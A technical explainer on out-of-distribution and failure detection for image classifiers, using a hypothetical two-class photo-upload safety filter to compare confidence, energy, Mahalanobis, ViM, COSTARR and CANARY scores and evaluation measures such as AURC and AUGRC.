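ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, starts from the directions along which the training features vary most. If these are the columns of a matrix P, the residual is the length of whatever lies outside them:

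r = ‖φ − PPᵀφ‖

ViM multiplies r by a constant and appends the result to the logits as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class. The probability of that class is the final score, so ViM uses both features and logits.

### Which scores change when the signal disappears

The rank-one filter from the discussion of feature shrinkage shows how these scores differ. Its final layer responds only to the direction (0.6, 0.8). Biases of −1.47 and 1.47 give it the constant of 0.05 used since that discussion. Suppose training features vary around their class means with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the familiar direction and 0.1 perpendicular to it.

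The table compares a typical safe photograph, with features at (−0.6, −0.8), with two images that both get p = 0.05. One image's features have shrunk to zero, and the other's have normal length but point in an unfamiliar direction, (0.8, −0.6). For simplicity, the neighbor row gives the distance to the closer of two stored photographs, one typical of each class.

| Score | Safe photograph | Shrunk features | Unfamiliar direction |
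|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.999998 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Energy score | 6.47 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 4 | 104 |
| Distance to nearest neighbor | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| ViM residual | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Confidence and energy each give the two drifted images the same score, because the filter's weights have already removed the difference between the images. Energy has no advantage over confidence here, even though the gap in energy looks larger than the gap in confidence. This filter's logits are always opposites, so the two scores rank every pair of images in the same order.

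Either score could still flag both images if the threshold were strict enough. Researchers usually set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of ordinary images. The detector then flags a drifted image with a confidence of 0.95 only if fewer than 5% of ordinary uploads have a confidence of 0.95 or less. A filter that separates its training classes very cleanly may meet that condition, but one that is often unsure about ordinary photographs will not.

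The feature-based scores detect the image in the unfamiliar direction. If ordinary features follow a normal distribution, 95% of them have a Mahalanobis distance below 6.0 from their class mean, and this image is at 104. The shrunk image is at 4, so the detector accepts it. If the standard deviation along the familiar direction were 0.3, the shrunk image would be at 11.1 and the detector would flag it.

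The ViM residual is zero for the shrunk image because the zero vector is in every subspace. The full ViM score does better, since it compares the residual with the logits. The virtual class has a probability of about 0.002 for the safe photograph and 0.18 for the shrunk image, whose ordinary logits are much smaller.

Shrunken features are a problem for Mahalanobis distance in large networks too. The average distance of training images from their own class means equals the number of features, which is 1,024 for the ImageNet network SwinV2-B. An image whose features are all zero has a distance of μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c from each class c. If that distance is below about 1,000 for any class, the detector rates the image as more ordinary than a typical training photograph.

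Müller and Hein found this kind of failure in SwinV2-B. Images with short feature vectors consistently scored as in-distribution, whether or not they were. Detection got worse when the researchers artificially shortened the feature vectors of OOD images and improved when they lengthened them. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors often fail on black and single-color images, which should be among the easiest to recognize as OOD.

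Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance. This improved detection across the 44 models tested and also helped with noise images. Scaling works when a short vector points in an unusual direction, but it discards the vector's length. If the upload filter computed features of (−0.03, −0.04) for a blank frame, p would be about 0.03, and scaling would turn the features into (−0.6, −0.8), exactly those of the typical safe photograph. Nearest-neighbor detectors that scale their features have the same weakness.

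### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors measure the wrong thing, whichever formula they use. Confidence and energy measure how uncertain a classifier is about which of its labels to assign, while feature distances measure whether an image produces unusual features. Neither is the probability that the image came from a different distribution, and training on ordinary images alone does nothing to make either one match that probability.

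Their simplest demonstration is the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, whose features detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. It classified its own three classes with 95% accuracy, but its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. A second network, trained on automobiles and trucks, labeled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labeled real trucks.

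Uncertainty can also be high on ordinary images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could reasonably have more than one label. Li and colleagues tried to separate those photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of pictures from other classes, and got an AUROC of only about 0.6. On a photo site, a confidence-based detector may be as likely to flag a swimwear picture close to the line between "safe" and "unsafe" as a thermal-camera image.

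#### The oracle test

To find out how much of the error was avoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ordinary images from a particular OOD set, whose images no real detector would have in advance. They trained it on late-layer features from four ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, and tested this "oracle" on new images from the same two sources.

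On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate OOD images from in-distribution ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, because an ordinary detector would have to find a boundary that the oracle missed even though it was trained with the correct labels. "Irreducible" is a little strong, because the oracle could only draw a flat boundary through late-layer features. A curved boundary or an earlier layer might separate images that it could not. The test does show that the usual features lack an easily accessible signal for some OOD images.

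A second comparison measured how much error came from irrelevant features. Most directions in the feature space are of little use for telling whether an image belongs to a particular OOD set, but Mahalanobis distance includes all of them. The experimenters found the main directions of variation in the ordinary and OOD features combined, then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

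Developers can't get that gain just by using fewer directions, because which directions help depends on the OOD images. With one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it much worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. An operator who chose directions using scanned documents could therefore make thermal-camera images harder to detect.

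*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a similar gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on different tests. It also traces one very poor result to a faulty test set rather than to the detector, so not every low score in this literature supports the argument.

For a safety gate, the argument is strongest when an unfamiliar image resembles familiar ones in all the features φ that the gate has learned. It is weaker when the image's features lie in an unfamiliar direction, because φ then retains the difference and a suitable distance measure can detect it.

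### Outlier exposure, ensembles and larger models

Li and colleagues examine the main ways to give a network more information about unfamiliar images and conclude that none removes the mismatch between what the network learns and what the detector needs.

Outlier exposure adds OOD images to training and penalizes confident predictions on them. The loss is

L = L_ordinary + α L_outlier

where L_outlier is the cross-entropy between the network's output on the added images and equal probabilities for all classes, and α sets its weight. For the upload filter, equal probabilities mean p = 0.5. If the effect carries over to new kinds of images, a low-confidence rule can flag them.

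In a test on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved detection of most sets of new objects but not of MNIST digits, which look very different from the natural images used as outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10%. This would be a bad trade for a photo site, whose filter needs to classify noisy or badly lit photographs correctly as well as detect strange ones.

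An "anything else" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The method can still be useful when operators know what to expect. A site that regularly receives blank frames and scanned pages can collect examples of both, but success on those would be little evidence that the class will work for the next unfamiliar format.

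#### Ensembles

Ensemble methods train several networks on the same task and use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Bayesian methods similarly use many possible settings of a network's weights. Li and colleagues object that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate. With unlimited data, only one setting would remain plausible and the uncertainty would vanish, even though OOD images would still exist.

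Their experiment supports this only for a narrow case. They trained a final linear layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the uncertainty in that layer's weights. As they added training images, OOD detection worsened and approached that of a single network. The members of a deep ensemble can differ much more, because they learn different features. They can agree on every ordinary photograph and still disagree on other inputs, and training on more ordinary photographs won't necessarily remove that disagreement.

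Drift toward the OCS causes a different problem for ensembles. If an image moves all the members to the same p of 0.05, they disagree too little to raise the alarm. An ensemble is more likely to help when its members settle on different constants, as the four ImageNet networks did on noise.

#### Scale

Larger networks trained on more varied data usually detect OOD images better, so Li and colleagues recommend broad pretraining. In their results, however, the benefit grows slowly. Even with the largest model they tested, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the oracle had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical detector did worse.

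They also report the miss rate, which is the share of OOD images a detector misses when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. Plain confidence had an average miss rate of 66.5% across 14 models and three OOD sets. For the largest DINOv2 model, its miss rate was 56.2% on ImageNet-OOD and 44.8% on iNaturalist.

Some of the improvement from scale may come from familiarity with the test images. Several of the best models in a larger comparison had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images. Their AUROC rose sharply, although their accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. A pretrained encoder may therefore do well on web photographs but less well at recognizing a corrupted upload.

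### How well detectors do in practice

The wrong-question argument shows that good detection isn't guaranteed, not that detectors usually fail. Detectors often do considerably better on far-OOD images than on near ones.

In the ImageNet comparison in *RankOOD* (2025), plain confidence missed 54.8% of near-OOD images and 35.4% of far-OOD images. Mahalanobis distance missed many more, 79.1% and 61.7% respectively. Both methods' better results on far-OOD images may come partly from how the benchmark groups images, since "far" partly means "easy to detect".

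That objection applies less to the CIFAR-10 results in *BootOOD* (2025), which mostly show the same pattern. For DICE, which discards the less important weights before computing the energy score, AUROC rose from 0.776 on near-OOD images to 0.852 on far-OOD ones. The exceptions include RankFeat, another detector that modifies a network's internal activations, whose AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.722.

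Near-OOD detection remains difficult even for very strong models. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images that ImageNet's creators mislabeled and that belong to none of its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labeled as an electric ray. These images went through the same selection as ordinary ImageNet images, so a detector can't rely on differences in how the two sets were collected.

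Rozumnyi and colleagues applied 21 detectors to eight classifiers. Even with the best detector for each classifier, the miss rate ranged from 64.4% for a linear classifier on the 7-billion-parameter network DINOv3 to 80.2% for ResNet50. On NINCO, an established near-OOD set, the miss rate of the best detector for the classifier EVA02-L was only about a quarter as high.

This difficulty may matter less for a gate than for an object classifier. Mistaking one fish for another is an error in ImageNet classification, but pictures of either fish are probably safe on a photo site. Letting through an unsafe image in a strange format would do more harm, and the far-OOD results are closer to that case.

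According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the standard far-OOD sets for ImageNet are iNaturalist, OpenImage-O (a varied collection of photographs) and a collection of textures. None of them represents the blank frames or unreadable uploads on which features are most likely to shrink, so a Mahalanobis detector could do well on all three and still accept a black image.

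#### The best detector depends on the network

The best score for one network may be a poor choice for another. Mahalanobis distance did badly in the *RankOOD* comparison, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found that versions of it were the best detectors for six of the eight classifiers they tested. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images does not reliably predict how well a score will work with it. SwinV2-B is more accurate on ImageNet than the vision transformer ViT-B16-augreg, at 87.1% against 84.5%. Yet Müller and Hein found that plain Mahalanobis distance missed 58.2% of NINCO images with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with ViT-B16-augreg.

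Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. They used CLIP to measure how far each OOD set was from the training images and grouped the sets by that distance into near, middle and far, so "far" was not defined by how easy a set is to detect.

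| Network | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (VGG-13) | Energy and largest logit most consistent | Scores based on distance to class boundaries, class directions or stored training features |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | No single family best | Mainly residual and ViM scores, with some others |

The comparison used risk-coverage curves instead of AUROC to measure how well each score ranked unreliable predictions below reliable ones, so its numbers can't be compared directly with the others. The change in ranking is still evidence for using scores based on information outside the usual feature directions in a gate built on a vision transformer, at least when the image is far from the training data.

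Training alone can also change how well a detector works. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture that were trained on ImageNet in different ways. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary of its results for 56 networks and 21 detectors, no detector was best for every training method. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to the original training recipe, then declined slightly for newer recipes that raised accuracy through strong regularization. Retraining a gate to make it more accurate could therefore make an unchanged detector less effective.

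Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to choose detectors without using any OOD images. They measured how tightly each network's training features clustered by class and how well the classes lined up with the final-layer weights, and used this to predict a shortlist of good detectors. They learned the rule on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18. The shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the single strongest detector, depending on how far the OOD images were from the training data.

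The result is less impressive than it looks, because the shortfall is measured for the best of about eight shortlisted scores, and an operator would still have to find which one that is. The method also did no better than a random shortlist of the same size on fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet models. Many current gates use large pretrained transformers, and operators still have to test detectors on these models to choose one.

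None of these comparisons used a training set with a rare class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier expect scores based on logits and probabilities to deteriorate first under such an imbalance, but they did not test this. Their expectation is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' poor results from plain confidence after heavily imbalanced training. This is another reason not to rely on confidence alone in an upload filter with a fixed 95% confidence threshold.

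### Recovering information that the final layer discards

Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis is that small weights in the final layer suppress features that could reveal an unknown class. Their method, COSTARR, tries to recover this evidence by using the numbers before the layer adds them together.

For the predicted class j, COSTARR uses the original features F and their products with that class's weights, H = F ⊙ W_j, where ⊙ means multiplying the vectors entry by entry. The logit is the sum of the entries of H plus a bias. COSTARR joins F and H into one vector C and compares its direction with the mean vector μ for that class:

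S = λ · ½(1 + C · μ / (‖C‖ ‖μ‖))

Here λ is the largest logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The score is high only if this logit is large and the pattern of features is typical of the predicted class.

Summing the products hides their individual values, as the unfamiliar direction in the upload filter shows. The "safe" weights are (−3, −4), so the image's products are H = (−2.4, 2.4), which cancel and add nothing to the logit. For a typical safe photograph, H is (1.8, 3.2), and both entries count toward "safe". If the typical photographs also serve as the class means and set the range of the logits, COSTARR gives the safe photograph a score of 1, the unsafe photograph 0.77 and the unfamiliar image 0.38. The filter's confidence in the unfamiliar image is still 0.95.

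An ImageNet example from Rabinowitz and colleagues shows the same pattern. For one class, known images had an average logit of 8.959, and unknown images that the network assigned to the class averaged 8.143. Their average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369, which separate the two groups much more clearly. The test is demanding because it used the unknown images with the most confident predictions, but it covers only one class.

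Across five architectures, COSTARR outperformed the methods it was compared with on all four main OOD sets. The main measure was overall accuracy at a threshold chosen in advance, counting both correct labels for known images and correct rejections of unknown ones. On NINCO, COSTARR scored 0.693 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.675 for plain confidence. With the transformer Hiera-H, it scored 0.788, compared with 0.758 for the strongest earlier method.

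The gains are consistent but fairly small, and most of the useful information seems to come from features that other detectors already use. In a threshold-independent variant of the test, ResNet-50 scored 0.681 on NINCO with the original features alone, 0.365 with the products alone and 0.699 with the full method. The experiments support combining the original features with the products, but they don't show that suppressed features are the main reason detectors fail.

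COSTARR also needs some OOD images to set its threshold, for which Rabinowitz and colleagues used 10,000 photographs from OpenImage-O. They tested it only on thousand-class models. Each class in a two-class gate contains a much wider variety of pictures, so a single average for "safe" may not describe any of them well.

A detector that relies on a classifier's features can't recover image information missing from those features. Sivaprasad and Fritz use a network that can trace its output back to the image, and they treat any part of the image the trace doesn't explain as possibly new. Their method targets the blind spot for new features that the familiarity hypothesis implies. Adding it to a nearest-neighbor score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests. The method requires a specially built network, so developers can't simply attach it to an existing gate.

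### How many alarms are real

Even a reasonably good detector can produce mostly false alarms when OOD images are rare. Suppose a site receives 10,000 images, 1% of them OOD, and its detector flags 70% of the OOD images and 5% of the ordinary ones. It will raise 70 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Ordinary images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
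| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 70 true alarms and 495 false ones, and it misses 30 OOD images. Only 12% of the alarms are true. At one minute per image, reviewers would spend more than nine hours on the alarms, including over eight on false ones.

If π is the share of uploads that are OOD, t the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of ordinary images that it flags, the proportion of alarms that are real is

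πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

With the same detector, 61% of alarms are real when a tenth of uploads are OOD, and 1.4% are real when one in a thousand is. For half the alarms to be real at π = 0.01 and t = 0.7, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7%. A stricter threshold could achieve that, but it would miss more OOD images.

The gate may decide some of the 30 silent misses correctly, and those are not silent failures. If it passes all 30 and 5% are unsafe, the site publishes one or two unsafe images without an alarm. If people are deliberately using strange formats to get past the filter and 30% are unsafe, it publishes nine.

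A detection rate of 70% is also an average over different kinds of OOD image. Suppose 30 of the 100 OOD images are blank or unreadable uploads that have drifted to p = 0.05, and the detector flags only the other 70. The totals in the table would be the same, but the detector would provide no protection against the failure that the operators added it to catch.

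## Whether confidence scores catch wrong decisions

An alarm about an unfamiliar image is useful to a gate's operators only if it helps them catch a wrong decision. Failure detection methods try to identify wrong decisions directly, usually by flagging low confidence.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong decisions

Suppose a shop uploads an ordinary swimwear photograph, similar to thousands in the upload filter's training set. The filter gives it p = 0.6, and the site wrongly blocks it. The image is in-distribution, so even a perfect OOD detector would not flag it. Conversely, an OOD detector should flag the harmless engineering diagram from the earlier example, even though the site is right to pass it.

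Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should look for errors like the one on the swimwear photograph. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the right one. The scope is specific to each model, so retraining the filter on the same photographs can change its scope without changing which images are OOD. Even training images can lie outside the scope. One network in the study misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images it was trained on.

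Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector from the known labels to find the best that OOD detection could achieve. They tested it with two network designs and 27 OOD sets, which contained new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks. On the sets with new classes, it caught a median of just under 93% of errors. It missed more errors on the other sets, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

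Those test sets contained a much larger share of OOD images than an ordinary site probably receives. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 uploads are OOD. The filter misclassifies 2% of the ordinary images (198 errors) and passes all the OOD images, 5 of which are unsafe. A perfect OOD detector would catch 5 of the 203 errors and raise 95 false alarms. If 30 of the OOD images were unsafe, it would catch 30 of 228 errors.

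This count treats all errors as equally harmful, which favors failure detection. Developers can estimate the error rate on ordinary photographs before they release a filter, but someone who finds a strange format that always passes can use it repeatedly. OOD detection can therefore still be valuable, but operators cannot infer from its success rate how many wrong decisions they will catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is OOD.

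### How to measure failure detection

In selective classification, a system accepts and acts on a classifier's decision only if the confidence score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it withholds the decision and may, for example, send the image to a person. Accepting a decision doesn't always mean passing the image, since the decision may be to block it. Kang and colleagues used one version of this method when they trained networks to predict rewards and abstain. More often, developers add a threshold to a classifier that is already trained.

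Three quantities describe the result at a given threshold:

- Coverage is the share of all decisions that the system accepts.
- Selective risk is the share of accepted decisions that are wrong.
- Generalized risk is the share of all decisions that are both accepted and wrong.

Suppose the upload filter makes five decisions, A to E. Decision B passes an unsafe scan. The filter's output for that scan has drifted to p = 0.05, so the decision has a confidence of 0.95. In the table, the confidence threshold starts high enough to accept only the most confident decision, then drops to accept one more at a time.

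| Newly accepted decision | Confidence | Result | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | Right | 0.2 | 0/1 = 0 | 0/5 = 0 |
| B | 0.95 | Wrong | 0.4 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| C | 0.90 | Right | 0.6 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| D | 0.80 | Right | 0.8 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| E | 0.60 | Wrong | 1.0 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it, AURC, is approximately the average of the five selective risks, (0 + 0.50 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.40)/5 = 0.297, and lower values are better. If the two wrong decisions had the lowest confidence, AURC would be 0.13. The difference, 0.167, is the excess AURC (e-AURC), which researchers use to compare how well confidence scores rank correct decisions above wrong ones.

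Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose using generalized risk instead. The area under that curve, AUGRC, is the rate of undetected failures averaged over all coverage levels. For right-or-wrong decisions, it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is the accuracy and AUROC_f is the probability that a right decision has higher confidence than a wrong one. In the example, a is 0.6, and the right decision has higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs. AUGRC is therefore (1/3)(0.6)(0.4) + ½(0.4)² = 0.16. Joining the points in the table with straight lines, starting from zero, gives the same area. A perfect ranking would give 0.08, and random scores would give 0.2 on average.

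The two measures penalize confident errors differently. Swapping wrong decision B with A at the top of the ranking would raise AURC by 0.20, while swapping wrong decision E with D at the bottom would raise it by only 0.05. Either swap would raise AUGRC by 0.04.

Traub and colleagues found that a method scored better on AURC than its competitor on CIFAR-10, despite lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because the competitor made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. They also found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

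Neither measure alone shows whether a gate is safe. Suppose 5% of a site's far-OOD uploads are unsafe and the filter gives every far-OOD upload p = 0.05. All the decisions then have a confidence of 0.95, so no threshold can separate the wrong ones from the right ones. With ties broken at random, AURC would be only about 5%, because 95% of the images are harmless. Generalized risk can penalize each kind of error differently, so developers could, for example, count one passed unsafe image as heavily as 19 wrongly blocked harmless ones. They could also report results for unsafe images separately.

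### Benchmarks on ordinary and shifted images

In November 2022, Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from four research fields that had mostly used separate tests. Their six datasets covered tissue samples, house numbers, everyday objects and animals photographed by camera traps. Some test images were ordinary, some were corrupted, and others showed new subclasses of known classes or entirely new classes.

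No method from the literature beat plain confidence across this range. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the confidence over 50 runs with randomly switched-off units, sometimes helped. OOD methods led mainly on far-OOD images from new classes. The table gives AURC as a percentage for a vision transformer.

| Training data | Test images | Plain confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
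| BREEDS | New subclasses | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | New subclasses | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | 0.98 | 1.60 |
| House numbers | Ordinary images and CIFAR-10 objects | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary images and TinyImageNet objects | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary images and house numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

Mahalanobis distance was slightly better than plain confidence in two of the three tests with far-OOD images. The far-OOD tests also favored OOD detectors, because they counted every image from a new class as a failure and left out errors on ordinary images. A gate can classify a new kind of harmless picture correctly, so the advantage might be smaller for a gate. Plain confidence was clearly better on new subclasses, which are closer to the case of an unfamiliar type of weapon.

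Jaeger and colleagues also found that limited numerical precision can make confidence look worse than it is, because softmax probabilities very close to 1 can be rounded to exactly 1. For the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC_f was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers. In a two-class filter, logit differences of 18 and 30 both give a 32-bit probability of 1. Storing the logit difference d instead of the confidence would keep these decisions in order.

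#### Medical images without a deliberate shift

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, which showed colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal organs, chests, breast tumors and retinas. They focused on familiar images because these make up most of the inputs in a typical clinic.

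None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat plain confidence, and tests with two other network designs gave the same result. The scores separated right from wrong predictions much better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset. But at a false-alarm rate of 20%, they missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

Better calibration would not necessarily help confidence scores catch wrong decisions. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that made the same predictions. The first model's confidence matched its chance of being right, while the second model's confidence was the same set of values rescaled to between 0.9 and 1. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors because rescaling did not change the order of the predictions by confidence.

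For binary tasks with a threshold other than 0.5, Bernhardt and colleagues defined confidence as the probability of the class the system chose, which need not be the more probable one. For example, an upload filter that blocks images when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.03 would block an image that drifts to 0.05. The largest class probability would be 0.95, but the probability of the chosen class would be only 0.05, so a low-confidence rule based on the chosen class would flag the image. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would choose "safe", and both probabilities would be 0.95.

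#### Medical images under shift

In 2023, Bungert and colleagues extended these tests to shifted images in four biomedical tasks. They added blur, noise and brightness changes, and held out images from particular clinics, databases or laboratory batches. They also held out variants of a disease, and call this a manifestation shift. The table compares the AURC of plain confidence with the lowest AURC among all nine scores, both as percentages.

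| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New source | New disease variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 / 14.4 | 18.6 / 17.9 | 23.1 / 22.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 49.3 / 45.5 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 / 7.5 | 55.6 / 54.3 | 32.4 / 31.8 | – |
| Lung nodules in CT scans | 6.7 / 4.0 | 8.2 / 7.1 | – | 12.1 / 11.5 |

The second number in each cell is optimistic because it comes from the best score, chosen after the results were known. It is still rarely much lower than the first on shifted images. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the scores could reliably prevent silent failures.

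The skin-lesion result is the most relevant to a gate, because the task has two classes and performance was excellent until the type of lesion changed. The developers trained the classifier to separate benign from malignant lesions but left one subtype of each out of the training data. On these subtypes, AURC rose from 0.54% to 49.3%, which means that nearly half of the accepted predictions were wrong, averaged over the possible thresholds. AURC combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of its confidence ranking, so this figure alone does not show how much each contributed.

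Results also varied within one kind of shift. A confidence score that a network learned during training was the best of the nine on skin images from a New York cancer center but did poorly on images from a Barcelona hospital. Monte Carlo dropout helped on brightened chest X-rays but hurt on darkened ones. A developer who tests only one new camera or one direction of brightness change could therefore choose a score that fails on another.

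Some of the misclassified images resembled training images of the wrong class. Brightening a picture of a malignant lesion made the skin look smoother and lighter, as it does in pictures of benign lesions, and the classifier's confidence rose. Bungert and colleagues also found images of malignant lesions from the New York center whose feature vectors lay deep among those of benign training images. Checking for low confidence or unusual feature vectors is unlikely to catch such errors.

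The finding that plain confidence is hard to beat has held up fairly well. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes elaborate alternatives as rarely better at detecting failures.

### Adding what confidence leaves out

CANARY, a method Shin and Kim published in October 2026, is a partial exception. It keeps confidence as the main signal and adds a measure of how unusual an image's features are for the predicted class.

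#### Why confidence misses most feature directions

If an image's features change by a small amount δ, the classifier's confidence changes by approximately the inner product of δ with the gradient, which points in the direction where confidence rises fastest. Small changes perpendicular to the gradient therefore have almost no effect on confidence. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so near any given image, there are 767 mutually perpendicular directions in which small changes barely affect confidence.

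In a network with many classes, the gradient's direction differs from image to image, so this insensitivity is only local. It is more severe in a two-class gate because the logit difference d is always the same weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Changes along the 767 directions orthogonal to the weights therefore never affect confidence, however large they are, as in the rank-one filter.

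The number 767 is less damning than it sounds, because any single smooth score, including CANARY's, is locally insensitive to all but one direction. The important question is whether a second score responds to useful directions that the first one misses, and Shin and Kim tested this by experiment.

They found that many feature distances mostly repeat information already in the confidence score. Used alone on ViT-B/16, distances that compared an image with its predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than distances that compared it with the whole training set. Combining the distances with confidence reduced this advantage to about 0.2 points.

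#### How CANARY works

CANARY first collects the features of training images that the classifier classified correctly. It finds the 512 directions along which these features vary most. Like ViM, it then takes the residual outside those directions, but keeps the whole vector instead of only its length. For ViT-B/16, the residual covers the remaining 256 directions.

CANARY then measures the distance from the new image's residual to the 100th-closest residual in its predicted class. Searching the whole training set instead worked worse on natural shifts. With ViT-B/16, it made the combined score worse than confidence alone on one set of difficult photographs.

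Distances and confidences have different scales, so CANARY converts both to percentiles among correctly classified validation images. A distance percentile s_r of 0.01 means that only 1% of those images had a larger distance. A confidence percentile s_m of 0.10 means that 10% had an equal or lower confidence. The final score is

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

where the weight w comes from clean validation images. A low S suggests an error.

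How much CANARY helps depends heavily on the weight w. Suppose the upload filter is 95% confident in a drifted image, which puts the image at the 10th confidence percentile, and its residual is at the 1st percentile. With w = 0.9, S is −2.53. An image with a residual at the 50th percentile would get the same score if its confidence were at about the 6th percentile, so the unusual residual has the same effect as lowering the drifted image's confidence from the 10th percentile to about the 6th. With w = 0.7, the effect would be the same as lowering it to about the 2nd.

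#### Many small gains

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks on 77 shifted image sets each: 15 corruptions at five strengths, a set of difficult natural photographs and a set of artistic renditions. CANARY did at least as well as plain confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and image set by e-AURC, and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002.

The average gains varied with the network.

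| Network | e-AURC × 1,000, confidence | e-AURC × 1,000, CANARY | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 56.9 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

e-AURC fell by less than 1% for ViT-B/16 and by about 11% for EfficientNet-B4, but with EfficientNet-B4 a wrong prediction still had a better score than a right one in about 16% of pairs. The 385 combinations are far from independent, since 375 of them involve corrupted versions of the same validation images. Because w ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, CANARY stayed close to plain confidence, which limits how much worse than plain confidence it could do.

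CANARY helped more where plain confidence was weaker. In two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning, plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.8783 in the first and 0.8651 in the second on clean images. CANARY raised the average AUROC on shifted images by 0.08 percentage points in the first and 0.42 in the second. A developer can therefore use clean images to get a rough idea of whether CANARY is worth adding.

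An OOD detector can do worse than chance as a failure detector. In the same comparison, Mahalanobis distance on ViT-B/16 had an average AUROC of 0.423 for separating right from wrong predictions.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't catch an image whose features are typical of the wrong class, like some of the malignant lesions that resembled benign ones. CANARY might also miss blank frames, as Mahalanobis distance can. It would rate a frame as typical if the frame's features shrank so far that its residual lay in the middle of a class's residuals. Shin and Kim's tests included no blank frames or two-class gates.

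*ShiftGuard* (2026) studies a similar combination of confidence and feature distance at fixed error rates of 5% and 10%. Its experiments use only clean, familiar images, so they provide no evidence about distribution shift.

### When a detector misses an object

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. If it misses an object completely, there is no box and so no score to check. A site that uses a detector to block images of weapons would therefore pass an image if the detector missed the weapon, and there would be no low-confidence prediction to flag.

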